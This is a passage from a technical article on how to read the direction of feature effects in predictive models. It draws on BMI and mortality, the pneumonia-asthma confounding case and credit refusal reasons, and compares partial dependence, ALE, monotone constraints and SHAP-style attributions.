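| 40 | 3.5% | 4.4% |

The direction depends on which two BMI values we compare. Risk falls between 20 and 30 and rises between 30 and 40, but it is still lower at 40 than at 20. Comparing only 20 with 40 would suggest that a higher BMI goes with lower risk.

The direction also depends on whether the patient has diabetes. Risk is lowest at a BMI of 27.2 for people without diabetes and 29.3 for people with it. Between those two values, a higher BMI goes with higher risk in people without diabetes and lower risk in people with it, although both curves are nearly flat there.

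The turning point differs between populations. *Body Roundness Index and Body Shape Index as Predictors for All‐Cause Mortality* puts the lowest risk at a BMI of 23.6 in a national cohort. *Impact of diabetes mellitus and body mass index on long-term survival* puts it at 32 among patients with a completely blocked coronary artery. An increase in BMI from 25 to 30 is associated with higher risk in the national cohort and lower risk in the heart patients.

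The two sides of the curve can also differ in steepness. In *Body Mass Index and Risks of More Than 40 Cause‐Specific Mortality*, a study of Chinese women, the turning point is a BMI of about 23.5. Below it, each 5-unit increase in BMI multiplied the hazard of premature death by 0.61. Above it, the hazard ratio for the same increase was 1.06, with a confidence interval from 0.98 to 1.14.

When risk falls and then rises with BMI, a regression with one coefficient for BMI has to combine both parts of the curve into one number. This may explain why, in the UK Biobank mortality study, BMI ranked first in the random forest, which could use both parts, but had an uncertain direction in the Cox regression. Weng and colleagues report that they tested more flexible curves, but their final Cox model has a single coefficient for the logarithm of BMI, so its predicted risk can only rise or only fall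 as BMI increases.

Averages can also hide a U-shaped relationship. In the same study, survivors and people who died had the same average diastolic blood pressure, but the standard deviation was 10.4 among survivors and 10.9 among those who died. Very low and very high pressures were therefore both slightly more common among those who died. If both groups followed bell curves, the odds of death would be about 18% higher at 20 points above or below the average than at the average. This comparison leaves out age and every other feature, so it is only a hint about what the forest learned.

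### Effects that depend on another feature

An interaction can also leave a feature without a single direction. Suppose two independent features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, contribute

(x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½)

The slope for x₁ is x₂ − ½. It is +0.4 when x₂ = 0.9 and −0.4 when x₂ = 0.1, and it averages zero across cases. For each case, the effect of x₁ is a straight line that slopes up if x₂ is above ½ and down if x₂ is below ½, whereas the U-shaped feature changed direction at the same point for every case.

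A tree has trouble finding such an effect because the first cut on either feature, wherever it falls, leaves an average contribution of zero on both sides and so reduces no variance. With real data, chance differences decide the first split. Suppose it falls at x₁ = ½. Within each half of the data, x₂ now has a direction, and a cut at x₂ = ½ separates averages that are 1/8 apart. x₂ then gets a score of ¼ × (1/8)² = 1/256 and x₁ gets zero, although the two features play identical roles. Averaging over many trees evens out the difference.

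The table compares the four effects. The permutation scores again assume a model that reproduces each effect exactly.

| Contribution to the outcome | Gini importance in the limit | Permutation importance | Average slope | Cases with a positive slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.258x | 1/180 | 1/90 | +0.258 | 100% |
| −0.258x | 1/180 | 1/90 | −0.258 | 0% |
| (x − ½)² | 1/180 | 1/90 | 0 | 50% |
| (x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½), scored for x₁ | A share of 1/144 | 1/72 | 0 | 50% |

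The interaction has the highest permutation importance of the four, but it does not have the clearest direction.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a model of the risk of dying from pneumonia. The model adds up a separate curve for each feature and ten terms for pairs of features. The term for age and cancer falls with age among patients who have cancer and rises with age among those who do not. The researchers suggest that childhood and adult cancers differ.

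This does not prove that older cancer patients have a lower total risk, because the model also has a separate curve for age. That curve rises by about 0.6 on the log-odds scale between patients under 50 and those over 85, and the plotted range of the pair term is about 0.7. For cancer patients the two could nearly cancel, in which case their predicted risk would hardly change with age.

### Alone, or among similar patients

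Correlated features create a different problem. A feature can have one sign when it is the only feature in the model and the opposite sign once other features are in the model too. An invented data set of 400 people shows how:

| | Deaths among people with high body fat | Deaths among people with low body fat |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 10 of 50 (20%) | 24 of 150 (16%) |
| Women | 12 of 150 (8%) | 2 of 50 (4%) |
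| Everyone | 22 of 200 (11%) | 26 of 200 (13%) |

High body fat goes with a death rate 4 points higher among men and 4 points higher among women. In the whole group, it goes with a rate 2 points lower. Men have a death rate 12 points higher than women with the same level of body fat, and they make up 25% of the high-fat group but 75% of the low-fat group. The overall difference is therefore

difference alone = difference within each sex + effect of being male × difference in the share of men

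−2 = +4 + 12 × (0.25 − 0.75)

A model that uses only body fat will learn a negative direction for it, while a model that also uses sex can learn a positive one. Both make accurate predictions from the information they have. Within a single tree, the sign of the difference between the two sides of a split on body fat can depend on whether the tree has already split on sex.

The invented table has a real counterpart in UK Biobank, where sex could explain why people who died had slightly less body fat on average than survivors. Testing this requires the typical body fat of each sex. Bradbury, Guo and colleagues (2017), in *Association between physical activity and body fat percentage, with adjustment for BMI*, report averages of 24.4% for men and 35.5% for women among UK Biobank participants without a long-term illness. Women made up 54.8% of survivors and 39.3% of those who died. If body fat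 depended only on sex, the averages would be

survivors: 0.548 × 35.5 + 0.452 × 24.4 = 30.5%

people who died: 0.393 × 35.5 + 0.607 × 24.4 = 28.8%

Sex alone would therefore produce a gap of 1.7 points, but the observed gap is only 0.5. The 1.2-point difference suggests that people who died had more body fat than survivors of the same sex, so the direction probably reverses once sex is held fixed. This calculation is rough because it applies averages from healthier participants to everybody and ignores age, even though the people who died were about five years older when they joined.

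Research within one sex gives a similar result. *Adiposity Status Close to Diagnosis and Its Association with Prostate Cancer Survival* followed 3,685 men in UK Biobank who had prostate cancer and a body fat measurement. Each 5% increase in body fat was associated with a hazard of death 1.24 times as high. For measurements taken before diagnosis, the ratio was 1.13 (confidence interval 1.00 to 1.28). These men may not be representative of the other participants.

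Even within each sex, the association may not have a single sign. Dong, Peng and colleagues (2018) found a U-shaped relationship between body fat and mortality in 16,415 American adults (*Joint association between body fat and its distribution with all-cause mortality*).

Weng and colleagues' forest, which ranked body fat seventh, had many features besides sex to hold fixed, including BMI. In Bradbury and colleagues' data, BMI's correlation with body fat was 0.79 in men and 0.85 in women. If two men have the same height and weight but different body fat, the one with more fat has less muscle and other lean tissue. Comparing them is different from comparing a heavier man with a lighter one, and could give a different sign. The phrase "the direction of body fat" is incomplete unless the analyst lists the features held fixed.

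### Pneumonia patients with asthma

The direction a model gives a feature can be clear and accurate but dangerous to act on. The best-known case began with a project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, used records of 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals. They trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The 46 features, which included asthma, described each patient's history, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray around the time of admission.

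The models did well by the project's own measure. Among the roughly 30% of patients each model ranked most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5% died. Caruana and colleagues report that a neural network outperformed logistic regression in the wider project, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 on one data set and a lead of about 0.02 on another.

Another of the methods produced readable rules, one of which predicted a lower risk of dying for pneumonia patients with a history of asthma. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk abstract by a member of the project, describes how the researchers took this rule to the doctors. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor for pneumonia, but thought the pattern in the data was probably real. Hospitals usually admitted these patients directly to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that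 they died less often than other patients.

Treatment can reverse the sign of an effect in the data. In an invented example, pneumonia kills 10% of patients without asthma and 20% of patients with it under ordinary hospital care, and intensive care reduces the risk for patients with asthma to 5%. If all patients with asthma receive intensive care and the others receive ordinary care, the death rates in the data are 5% with asthma and 10% without. The model learns that asthma lowers risk by 5 points, although asthma raises risk by 10 points when both groups receive ordinary care. The model could not make that second comparison because none of its 46 features recorded whether a patient went to intensive care.

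The test on 4,352 patients could not reveal the problem because those patients came from the same hospitals and received the same kinds of treatment. A prediction of low risk for someone with asthma was therefore usually correct. But if doctors sent the patient home because of that prediction, it would no longer be correct, because the patient would miss the treatment that had kept the risk low.

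The logistic regression had learned the same pattern, but the researchers could see the negative coefficient for asthma and change it to zero or a positive number. They assumed that the neural network had learned the pattern too. They could have retrained the network without asthma, but they did not know what other similar patterns it had learned. They mention pregnancy as a possibility, since pregnant women with pneumonia may also receive more aggressive treatment. The project therefore used logistic regression, despite its lower accuracy.

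Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained their newer model on the same 14,199 patients, of whom 10.9% had died. It reached an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression, and it again predicted lower risk for patients with asthma. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, patterns the earlier project had not noticed. The researchers suspected the same cause, that these patients receive care sooner or more intensively, but had not confirmed it.

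Whether the negative sign is a mistake depends on how people use the model. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers the unrepaired model good for health insurers but not for treatment decisions. An insurer wants to know how many patients with asthma will die under the care hospitals already give, while a doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs to know what would happen without that care.

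### What a ranking would have shown about asthma

An importance ranking would not have exposed the asthma problem, wherever asthma ranked. A high rank would have reassured the doctors, who already believed that asthma mattered, and given them no reason to suspect that the model used it in the opposite direction from what they expected.

A low rank is also plausible, because importance scores are small for features that few patients have. Suppose 5% of patients had asthma and it lowered their predicted risk by 8 points, in line with their actual death rate. Its permutation importance with squared error would be

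2 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.08² = 0.0006

This is about 1% of the score for smoking in the original example of 100 patients. An analyst who checked only the top ten features would probably never look at asthma, although an error could endanger every patient with asthma.

Caruana and colleagues use importance scores mainly to decide the order in which experts see the curves, and the experts then read the direction from each curve. They suggest several measures of importance, including the drop in AUC when the feature is removed and the largest contribution the feature makes for any patient, and conclude that no single measure is best. The largest contribution is useful for rare features because it does not shrink when few patients have the feature.

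### Drugs, tests and low weight as markers of illness

Asthma appeared to lower risk because it led to better treatment. A treatment can also appear to raise risk because sicker patients receive it. Caruana and colleagues' second model, trained on data from 195,901 patients, used 3,956 features to predict whether a patient would return to the hospital within 30 days of leaving. It gave one patient a 93% chance of returning, and the six features that raised this prediction most were all drugs.

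They included two chemotherapy drugs, etoposide and doxorubicin, and ondansetron, which treats nausea from chemotherapy. Together, the six drugs added 1.54 to the log-odds, multiplying the odds by about 4.7. The researchers infer that the patient's cancer was responding poorly to treatment. Ondansetron has a positive direction in this model, but withholding it would not keep the patient out of the hospital.

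Digoxin, warfarin and statins may likewise act as markers of heart disease in Weng and colleagues' neural network. The network's inputs also included earlier diagnoses of coronary heart disease, but a yes-or-no diagnosis does not record how severe the disease is, which a prescription may indicate.

Doctors' decisions about which tests to order affect the data in a similar way. In the pneumonia data, a value of 0 for a laboratory test can mean that the result was normal or that nobody recorded one. The model predicts lower risk for patients with a 0 for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, probably because doctors do not order it for patients who look healthy. Heart rate is coded the same way, and 91% of patients have a value of 0. An increase from 0 to 20 beats per minute is therefore a change from a probably normal heart rate to a dangerously slow one, so "higher" and "lower"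 do not have their usual meaning.

The number of outpatient visits can either raise or lower a patient's predicted chance of returning to the hospital. A few recent visits raise it, while 100 to 200 in a year lower it. Many patients with that many visits are on dialysis and receive their regular care as outpatients.

Low weight may also be a sign of illness. In *Fitness, Fatness, and Mortality in Men and Women From the UK Biobank*, Tarp, Grøntved and colleagues (2021) explain that disease can cause weight loss before a diagnosis, which makes low BMI look more harmful and usually moves the apparent best BMI into the overweight or obese range. Smoking adds to the problem because smokers tend to weigh less.

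Alcohol may have had a similar effect in Chen and colleagues' data. Among people with diabetes, 18.3% of those with a normal weight had an alcohol-related disorder, compared with 4.1% of those with obesity. Most of the 17.3% risk at a BMI of 20 came from causes other than cancer and cardiovascular disease, with alcoholic liver disease among the most common. The main analysis did not adjust for alcohol, so it gives little reason to think gaining weight would protect a thin person with diabetes.

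Illness may not explain all of the higher risk at low BMI. In the study of Chinese women, excluding those who were already ill or who died within five years reduced this excess risk only slightly.

### When a model's direction is also causal

The direction of a feature's effect in a model matches the direction of its real-world effect only under certain conditions, and a model can predict accurately even when they do not hold. Each example above violates at least one of these conditions.

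The model has to include whatever influences both the feature and the outcome. A cancer's severity affects whether a patient receives ondansetron and whether they return to the hospital. Unless the other features capture that severity, the model will attribute part of the severity's effect to the drug.

An analyst who wants a feature's total effect should also avoid holding that feature's consequences fixed. Excess weight can cause high blood pressure, which can cause death. A model that compares people with different BMIs but the same blood pressure leaves out that part of the harm. For this reason, Chen and colleagues, who adjusted for hypertension in their main analysis, repeated it without adjusting for hypertension or related drugs. Weng and colleagues' forest included blood pressure and diabetes as features, so its direction for BMI with everything else fixed would not show the total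 effect of losing weight.

The data must contain comparable patients with different values of the feature. If every patient with severe disease takes a drug, no record shows what happens to such a patient without it, so the model's prediction for that case is a guess based on other patients.

Readers may overlook these conditions when a curve is detailed. In the pneumonia model, predicted risk jumps at ages 67 and 86. Retirement and a change of health insurance might explain the first jump, and the second might occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently. But Caruana and colleagues say such details could also come from overfitting, interactions, or correlation with measured or unmeasured features. They warn that some of the curves would change if they added or removed features and retrained the model.

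This also affects repairs. Setting the asthma term to zero removes its direct effect on the predictions. If the analyst instead deletes the asthma feature and retrains the model, a correlated feature such as wheezing could pick up part of the pattern, so the model might still underestimate the risk for patients with asthma.

A randomized trial can remove the link between illness and treatment, because chance decides who receives the treatment. Caruana and colleagues point out that randomizing patients' care is usually unethical. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless wanted their predictions carefully validated, preferably in randomized trials, before anyone relied on them to choose patients for treatment at home. Their records came entirely from people in the hospital, so even someone who read every feature's direction correctly could not tell from them how those patients would have done at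 home.

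## Which methods show direction, and when do they get it wrong?

Changing a feature's value and seeing how the prediction changes directly shows the direction of the feature's effect. Partial dependence plots and related curves do this for many values and many patients. Signed scores such as SHAP values instead divide one prediction among the features, so readers must compare several patients to see the direction. Both approaches can mislead when effects differ between patients or when features are correlated.

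### Partial dependence and individual curves

Friedman introduced partial dependence in the same 2001 paper as relative influence. The method works for any model:

1. Choose a value for the feature, such as a BMI of 20.
2. Give every patient in the data that value, leaving their other features unchanged.
3. Run the model on the altered records and average the predictions.
4. Repeat with other values, and plot the averages against the values.

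As a formula, for n patients,

partial dependence at v = (1/n) × sum, over the patients, of f(v, the patient's other features)

In the model that uses only smoking, the average rises from 17% to 50% as smoking goes from 0 to 1. In the exercise model, it falls from 43% to 10%. The plot therefore distinguishes two features that have identical importance scores. It also shows U-shaped effects. If the model has learned the contribution (x − ½)², the curve falls until x reaches ½ and then rises.

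The averaging in step 3 hides interactions. In the earlier example, a drug raised predicted risk from 40% to 60% for patients over 60 and lowered it from 40% to 20% for younger ones, and each age group made up half of the patients. The average prediction is therefore 40% whether everybody or nobody takes the drug, so the plot is flat, as it would be if the model ignored the drug.

As a remedy, Goldstein and colleagues proposed in 2014 drawing a separate line for each patient instead of averaging. These lines are called individual conditional expectation curves, and the partial dependence curve is their average. For the drug, half of the lines rise by 20 points and half fall by 20. Coloring the lines by age would show which patients' lines rise and which fall.

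Individual curves also distinguish a U-shaped effect, where every line falls and then rises, from the interaction (x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½), where the lines are straight but slope in different directions. The main drawback is clutter, because a study with half a million patients would produce half a million lines. An analyst can plot a random sample of the lines and report the share that rise.

### Accumulated local effects

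Changing one feature while keeping the others fixed can create impossible patients, the same problem that shuffling causes in permutation importance. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, showed this with 200 simulated cases in which two features, x₁ and x₂, were almost equal and the outcome was x₁ + x₂². A decision tree with 100 leaves fitted these data well, but the partial dependence curve for x₁ was much too high at low values because the method had combined low values of x₁ with high values of x₂, which never occurred together in the data. Apley then trained neural networks on 50 simulated data sets, and many of their partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful.

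This error can affect the direction too. Suppose x₁ and x₂ each range evenly from 0 to 1 and never differ by more than 0.1 in the same patient. A network has learned

prediction = x₁ + 12 × relu(x₂ − x₁ − 0.5)

The second term is zero for every real patient, so the prediction equals x₁, and the effect of x₁ is positive. But partial dependence also sets x₁ to 0 for patients whose x₂ is close to 1. The curve starts at 1.5, drops to 0.5 in the middle and ends at 1. Someone who compared the two ends would conclude that x₁ lowers the prediction.

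Another method averages the predictions only for patients who really have a given value. Apley calls the result a marginal plot and warns that it mixes the feature's effect with the effects of correlated features. In the invented data on body fat, the death rate was 11% among people with high body fat and 13% among the rest, so a marginal plot slopes down. But within each sex, the rate was 4 points higher among people with high body fat. Partial dependence shows the correct direction because it uses the same mix of men and women for both levels of body fat, which gives averages of 14% for high and 10% for low.

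Apley's own method, accumulated local effects (ALE), uses only small changes to real patients:

1. Divide the feature's range into intervals that contain about the same number of patients.
2. For each patient in an interval, make two predictions, one with the feature at the bottom of the interval and one with it at the top. Leave the other features unchanged.
3. Average the differences between the two predictions within each interval.
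4. Add up these averages from the lowest interval to the highest.
5. Shift the whole curve so that its average over the patients is zero.

Step 2 compares two predictions for the same patient, so the effects of correlated features cancel. With narrow intervals, ALE never evaluates the network above in the region where the second term matters, so its curve rises steadily. In Apley's simulations, the ALE curves stayed close to the true effects.

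ALE also needs less computation than partial dependence. It needs two predictions per person, however many intervals there are, while partial dependence needs one per person for every point on the curve. In Apley's example with real data, which has 30,162 people, a curve with 50 points would take about 1.5 million predictions with partial dependence and about 60,000 with ALE.

For yes-or-no features, ALE no longer avoids making predictions for impossible patients, such as pregnant men. These features have only one step, from 0 to 1, so ALE calculates the change in prediction across that step for every patient. This gives the same difference as partial dependence.

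Interactions between correlated features cause a different problem. Apley considers the model f = x₁x₂, where both features follow bell curves centered on zero. Each patient's line for x₁ is straight, and its slope is that patient's x₂. If the correlation is 0.8, patients with x₁ near 2 have an average x₂ of 1.6, so the average slope is +1.6 there and −1.6 near −2. Adding up these slopes gives a U-shaped curve, 0.4 × (x₁² − 1), although no individual patient has a U-shaped effect. (The paper prints twice this value, but the shape is the same.) Partial dependence gives a flat line. Apley considers it unclear which result is more meaningful, and advises against interpreting either without looking at the interaction.

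| What the model has learned | Partial dependence | Individual curves | ALE |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x − ½)² | Falls, then rises | All fall, then rise | Falls, then rises |
| Drug that harms older patients and helps younger ones | Flat | Half rise, half fall | Flat |
| x₁x₂, correlation 0.8 | Flat | Straight lines, half up and half down | Falls, then rises |
| x₁ + 12 × relu(x₂ − x₁ − 0.5), x₁ and x₂ nearly equal | Falls, then mostly rises | About half fall steeply at first | Rises |

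The vertical axis depends on which model output the analyst gives the method. *BRP-GABLE* (2026) applies ALE with 20 intervals to a Cox regression and plots the logarithm of the relative hazard. On that scale, a rise of 0.69 between two values of a feature means the predicted hazard doubles.

### Models with a direction built in

An analyst can also set a feature's direction before training. Boosting programs such as XGBoost accept a monotone constraint, for example that predicted risk must never fall as blood pressure rises. While growing a tree, the program rejects any split on blood pressure that would give patients with higher pressure a lower leaf value. It also limits the leaf values further down each branch so that later splits cannot undo the ordering. Each tree then obeys the constraint, so the sum of the trees does too.

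The constrained direction holds for every patient and every value, which no plot can guarantee, but the analyst chooses it rather than learning it from the data. If we require that exercise never lower predicted risk in the 100-patient example, the program has to reject the only useful split, so the model predicts 30% for everybody and exercise gets an importance score of zero. A wrong constraint therefore tends to flatten an effect instead of reversing it. Similarly, forcing the pneumonia models not to lower predicted risk for asthma would probably have removed the misleading benefit without showing how dangerous asthma is.

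A constraint also distorts U-shaped effects. If the true contribution is (x − ½)² and x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best non-decreasing fit by squared error is flat at 1/16 until x reaches 0.75, then follows the true curve. The true curve falls for half of the patients and rises for the other half, but the constrained model shows a rise for only a quarter of all patients and a flat effect for the rest.

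Analysts can test a constraint on an effect's direction by training the model three times, with the effect forced upwards, forced downwards and left free. If forcing it upwards makes predictions for new patients clearly worse, the data contradict that direction. If all three models predict equally well, the data provide little evidence about the direction, however plausible the constraint is.

### SHAP values

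SHAP starts from the difference between a patient's prediction and the average prediction, and divides it among the features. The method needs a value for every set of features S:

v(S) = average prediction when the features in S keep the patient's values and the other features take values from the data

With no features in S, this is the overall average. With all of them, it is the patient's own prediction. SHAP adds the features to S one at a time, records how much v changes when each one joins, and averages the changes over every possible order:

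contribution of feature j = average, over all orders, of [v(features before j, and j) − v(features before j)]

This is the widely used "interventional" version. A single feature can be added in only one order, so its contribution is the prediction minus the average of 30%. For a smoker, that is 0.50 − 0.30 = +0.20.

| | Patients coded 1 (40) | Patients coded 0 (60) | Average absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|
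| Smoking | +0.20 | −0.13 | 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.133 = 0.16 |
| Exercise | −0.20 | +0.13 | 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.133 = 0.16 |

The contributions show the direction of each effect, since they rise with smoking and fall with exercise. The usual global score, in the last column, does not show direction.

A single contribution does not show a direction either. People who do not exercise have a contribution of +0.13, although exercise lowers predicted risk, because a low value of a protective feature adds risk. In a linear model with independent or correlated features, the contribution is

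slope × (patient's value − average value)

so its sign depends on two other signs. A reader who knows that the model is linear, and whether the patient is above or below average, can work out the slope. For a U-shaped effect this fails. With (x − ½)², patients at 0.1 and 0.9 both have a contribution of about +0.077, but raising x slightly lowers the prediction for one and raises it for the other.

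Interactions complicate the picture further. The table gives the contributions, in percentage points, for the drug that harms older patients and helps younger ones.

| Patient | Predicted risk | Contribution of age | Contribution of the drug feature | Effect of taking the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 60, on the drug | 60% | +15 | +5 | +20 |
| Over 60, not on the drug | 40% | +5 | −5 | +20 |
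| 60 or younger, on the drug | 20% | −15 | −5 | −20 |
| 60 or younger, not on the drug | 40% | −5 | +5 | −20 |

For an older patient on the drug, SHAP attributes 5 points of predicted risk to the drug, but stopping it would lower predicted risk by 20 points. The drug's SHAP value differs by 10 points between older patients on and off the drug, which is half of the 20-point effect, because SHAP assigns the other half of the interaction to age.

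A summary plot would show patients on the drug at both +5 and −5, and patients not on it at the same two positions. This mixture is a sign that the feature has no single direction. Plotting the contributions separately for each age group shows the two opposite directions.

The interventional version of SHAP also has the problem of impossible patients, because it calculates v(S) by combining some of one patient's values with other patients' values, whether or not the combination could exist.

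### Signed scores from random forests

Some methods compute signed scores from the structure of a forest. Local MDI+ uses the fact that a tree makes the same predictions as a regression on its splits. For each tree, Liang and colleagues add the original features to this regression, include the patients left out of the tree's training, and refit it with a penalty on large coefficients. To score a feature for one patient, they multiply each of the feature's coefficients by the patient's value for that regression term, add the products, and average the sums over the trees.

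In the smoking example, without the penalty and the extra column, the contributions are +0.20 for a smoker and −0.13 for a non-smoker, the same as SHAP. The sign therefore has the same meaning as in SHAP, and the caution about low values of protective features applies here too. The full method changes the regression, so its scores describe the refitted model and may not add up to the forest's prediction.

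On twelve real data sets, models using only the features Local MDI+ selected predicted about 10% better on average than models using only features chosen by other local methods. Its rankings also changed less when Liang and colleagues retrained the forest with new random seeds. These tests rank features by the absolute value of their scores, so they are evidence that the method finds relevant features but don't check whether its signs are right.

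LocalLSSFind attaches a sign with a different meaning. Vuk, Ihlo and Behr (2026), in *Provable Recovery of Locally Important Signed Features and Interactions from Random Forest*, follow one case down every tree in the forest:

1. At each split, record the feature with a plus if the case has a value above the cut-off and a minus if it does not. Count only a feature's first appearance on the path, and ignore splits that barely reduce impurity.
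2. Calculate how often each combination of signed features appears on the case's paths.
3. Calculate how often the combination appears on random paths through the forest, with an adjustment for its size.
4. Report the combinations that are frequent enough by both measures, keeping the smallest one where they overlap.

The sign shows whether a high or a low value matters for the case, but not whether that value raises or lowers the prediction. In the 100-patient example, a smoker gets "smoking, plus" and someone who exercises gets "exercise, plus", although their predicted risks are 50% and 10%. A reader also needs the prediction, and even that may not be enough when some features raise it and others lower it.

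Vuk and colleagues prove that the method finds the right combinations under a specific model of the data:

expected outcome = β₀ + β₁ × (1 if every condition in group 1 holds, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (the same for group 2) + …

Each condition is a threshold, such as "age at most 25" or "at least four earlier offenses". As the data grow, the method returns exactly the groups whose conditions the case meets, with probability approaching 1. For a group with one feature, either side of the threshold counts. The coefficients β can be positive or negative, but the method does not return their signs.

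The proof assumes that the features are independent and evenly distributed, that no feature belongs to two groups, and that only a limited number of features matter. It also requires deep trees with reasonably balanced splits, each trained on all the data. Medical records rarely meet these conditions, and Vuk and colleagues expect the method to do worse as correlations increase.

In simulations with 20 features, LocalLSSFind usually distinguished the groups of features that applied to a case from those that did not, while a version of SHAP for trees failed. The comparison favors LocalLSSFind, because the data came from the model it assumes and SHAP is designed to explain predictions, not to recover the process behind the data. LocalLSSFind had difficulty with groups of four features. Few training cases share such a long path, and information about the individual case sometimes made the ranking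 worse.

Vuk and colleagues also applied the method to 3,373 defendants in Florida, using a forest that predicted who would receive a high score for violent reoffending from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. The forest gave two defendants the same 84% probability of a high score. For a 35-year-old woman with 13 earlier offenses, the method identified her large number of offenses as important. For a 23-year-old man with four earlier offenses, it identified the combination of his low age and relatively high number of offenses. The method doesn't show whether these features raised or lowered the predicted probability, but since the probability was high, they plausibly raised it.

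### What a SHAP value cannot establish

A patient may want to know whether raising one feature slightly would raise the predicted risk. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that SHAP values may be no help with this question. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

- A complete method gives contributions that add up to the prediction minus an average or baseline prediction.
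- A linear method gives contributions that add up when models do, so that the contributions for the sum of two models are the sums of their contributions.

SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up slopes between a baseline and the case. The theorem also requires a set of possible models rich enough that a model can behave in different ways near the patient while compensating elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

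Suppose somebody has a rule that turns the contributions into a "yes" or "no". Sensitivity is the rule's guaranteed chance of a correct "yes", whichever model is behind the contributions, and specificity is its guaranteed chance of a correct "no". The theorem states that

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1, so no rule can guarantee to do better than guessing.

Two models with a single feature, x, can give it the same contribution even when raising x has opposite effects on their predictions. Suppose x ranges evenly from 0 to 1 and a patient has x = 0.5. One model predicts x² and the other predicts (1 − x)². Both predict 0.25 for this patient and have an average prediction of 1/3, so x has a contribution of −0.083 in each. But raising x raises the prediction in the first model and lowers it in the second. Similar pairs exist for patients at other values of x, though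 they take more work to construct. The contribution depends on the prediction at one point and on averages, which can be the same for many different curves.

The theorem describes a worst case, so it does not mean that SHAP is misleading half of the time in practice. It does not apply when the reader knows that the model is linear. But the problem can occur even with simple curves such as x² and (1 − x)².

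*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) extends this result and identifies cases where explanations do help. An explanation counts as informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other cases that the patient's own prediction would have allowed. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. A patient's SHAP values depend only on the average prediction and on the predictions for cases that share at least one feature value with the patient. A deep enough tree can fit any finite set of other cases inside tiny leaves that avoid the patient's feature values, without changing the patient's SHAP values.

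SHAP becomes informative if the reader knows a limit on the tree's depth, because that also limits the number of leaves. A tree three levels deep, for example, has at most eight. This gives some support to using SHAP with simple models, but the support can be weak. The forest in the UK Biobank mortality study averaged the predictions of 200 three-level trees, and a single tree that made the same predictions could need up to 600 levels. At that depth, the proof requires an impossibly large sample.

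Günther and colleagues prove that for trees of unlimited depth, any finite number of explanations remains uninformative, so showing contributions for many patients, as in a summary plot, does not solve the problem. Their standard is strict, since an explanation has to rule out possibilities with certainty. They leave open whether many explanations could make some possibilities very unlikely, which is closer to how an analyst reads a plot. They also accept that such explanations are useful for exploring data and finding errors in code, and object mainly to relying on them in high-risk decisions.

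Good SHAP results on importance also do not guarantee good results on direction, or the reverse. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP values for features inside a neural network with the measured effects of changing those features. Scores for individual cases matched the direction of the effects better than scores averaged over all cases did, but they had no lasting advantage in matching the size of the effects.

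### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend starting from the question and evaluating the model repeatedly to answer it. For a yes-or-no feature and one patient, two predictions give an exact answer. For a numerical feature, the analyst must choose how much to change it, and if the effect is U-shaped, the answer can depend on that choice.

Repeating this for every patient gives a short table that an importance ranking could easily include. For the drug and age example it would be:

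| | Average change in predicted risk | Patients whose risk rises | Patients whose risk falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the drug | 0 points | 50% | 50% |
| Being over 60 instead of younger | +20 points | 50% | 0% |

The row for age has a remainder because patients who are not on the drug have a predicted risk of 40% whatever their age.

Answering a question about a whole range of values takes more predictions, and the number depends on how small a part of the curve the analyst wants to detect. If predicted risk behaves differently in 1% of the range, 299 random points have a 95% chance of including at least one from that part, but they could miss a narrower exception.

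Direct queries share two limits with the curves. Changing BMI but not waist circumference may describe a patient who could not exist, so the analyst should check whether the data contain similar people. The query also shows only how the model's prediction changes, which may not match what would happen to the patient, as in the asthma case.

### Reasons for refusing credit

American lenders have a legal duty that a global ranking cannot fulfill. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Credit Plainly's consumer guide *Adverse Action Notice* describes the same choice. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

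An invented model of default risk shows what goes wrong with a ranking. The lender refuses applicants with a predicted risk above 12%. The numbers in brackets are contributions to the predicted risk, in percentage points, compared with the average applicant.

| | Missed payments | Debt as a share of income | Years in current job | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect in the model | +6 points each | +0.4 points per percentage point | −1 point per year | |
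| Average applicant | 1 | 30% | 6 | 10% |
| Applicant A | 0 (−6) | 55% (+10) | 5 (+1) | 15% |
| Applicant B | 3 (+12) | 20% (−4) | 8 (−2) | 16% |

Suppose missed payments rank first for the model as a whole. They are the main reason for rejecting B, but A has never missed a payment and was rejected mainly because of debt. Local scores without signs would also fail. Missed payments have the second-largest contribution for A by absolute value, so the lender would list them as a reason for rejection even though A's clean record helped the application.

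When a lender refuses credit, the official commentary on Regulation B lets it name a factor, such as length of residence, without explaining how that factor counted against the applicant. The lender therefore does not have to state the direction of an effect, but has to know it to choose the right factors. The commentary has long described two acceptable ways to choose them. One compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, and the other compares them with the average for people who only just qualified. The two comparisons can produce different reasons for the same refusal. For a model that adds up separate effects, the comparison with all applicants gives the same numbers as SHAP.

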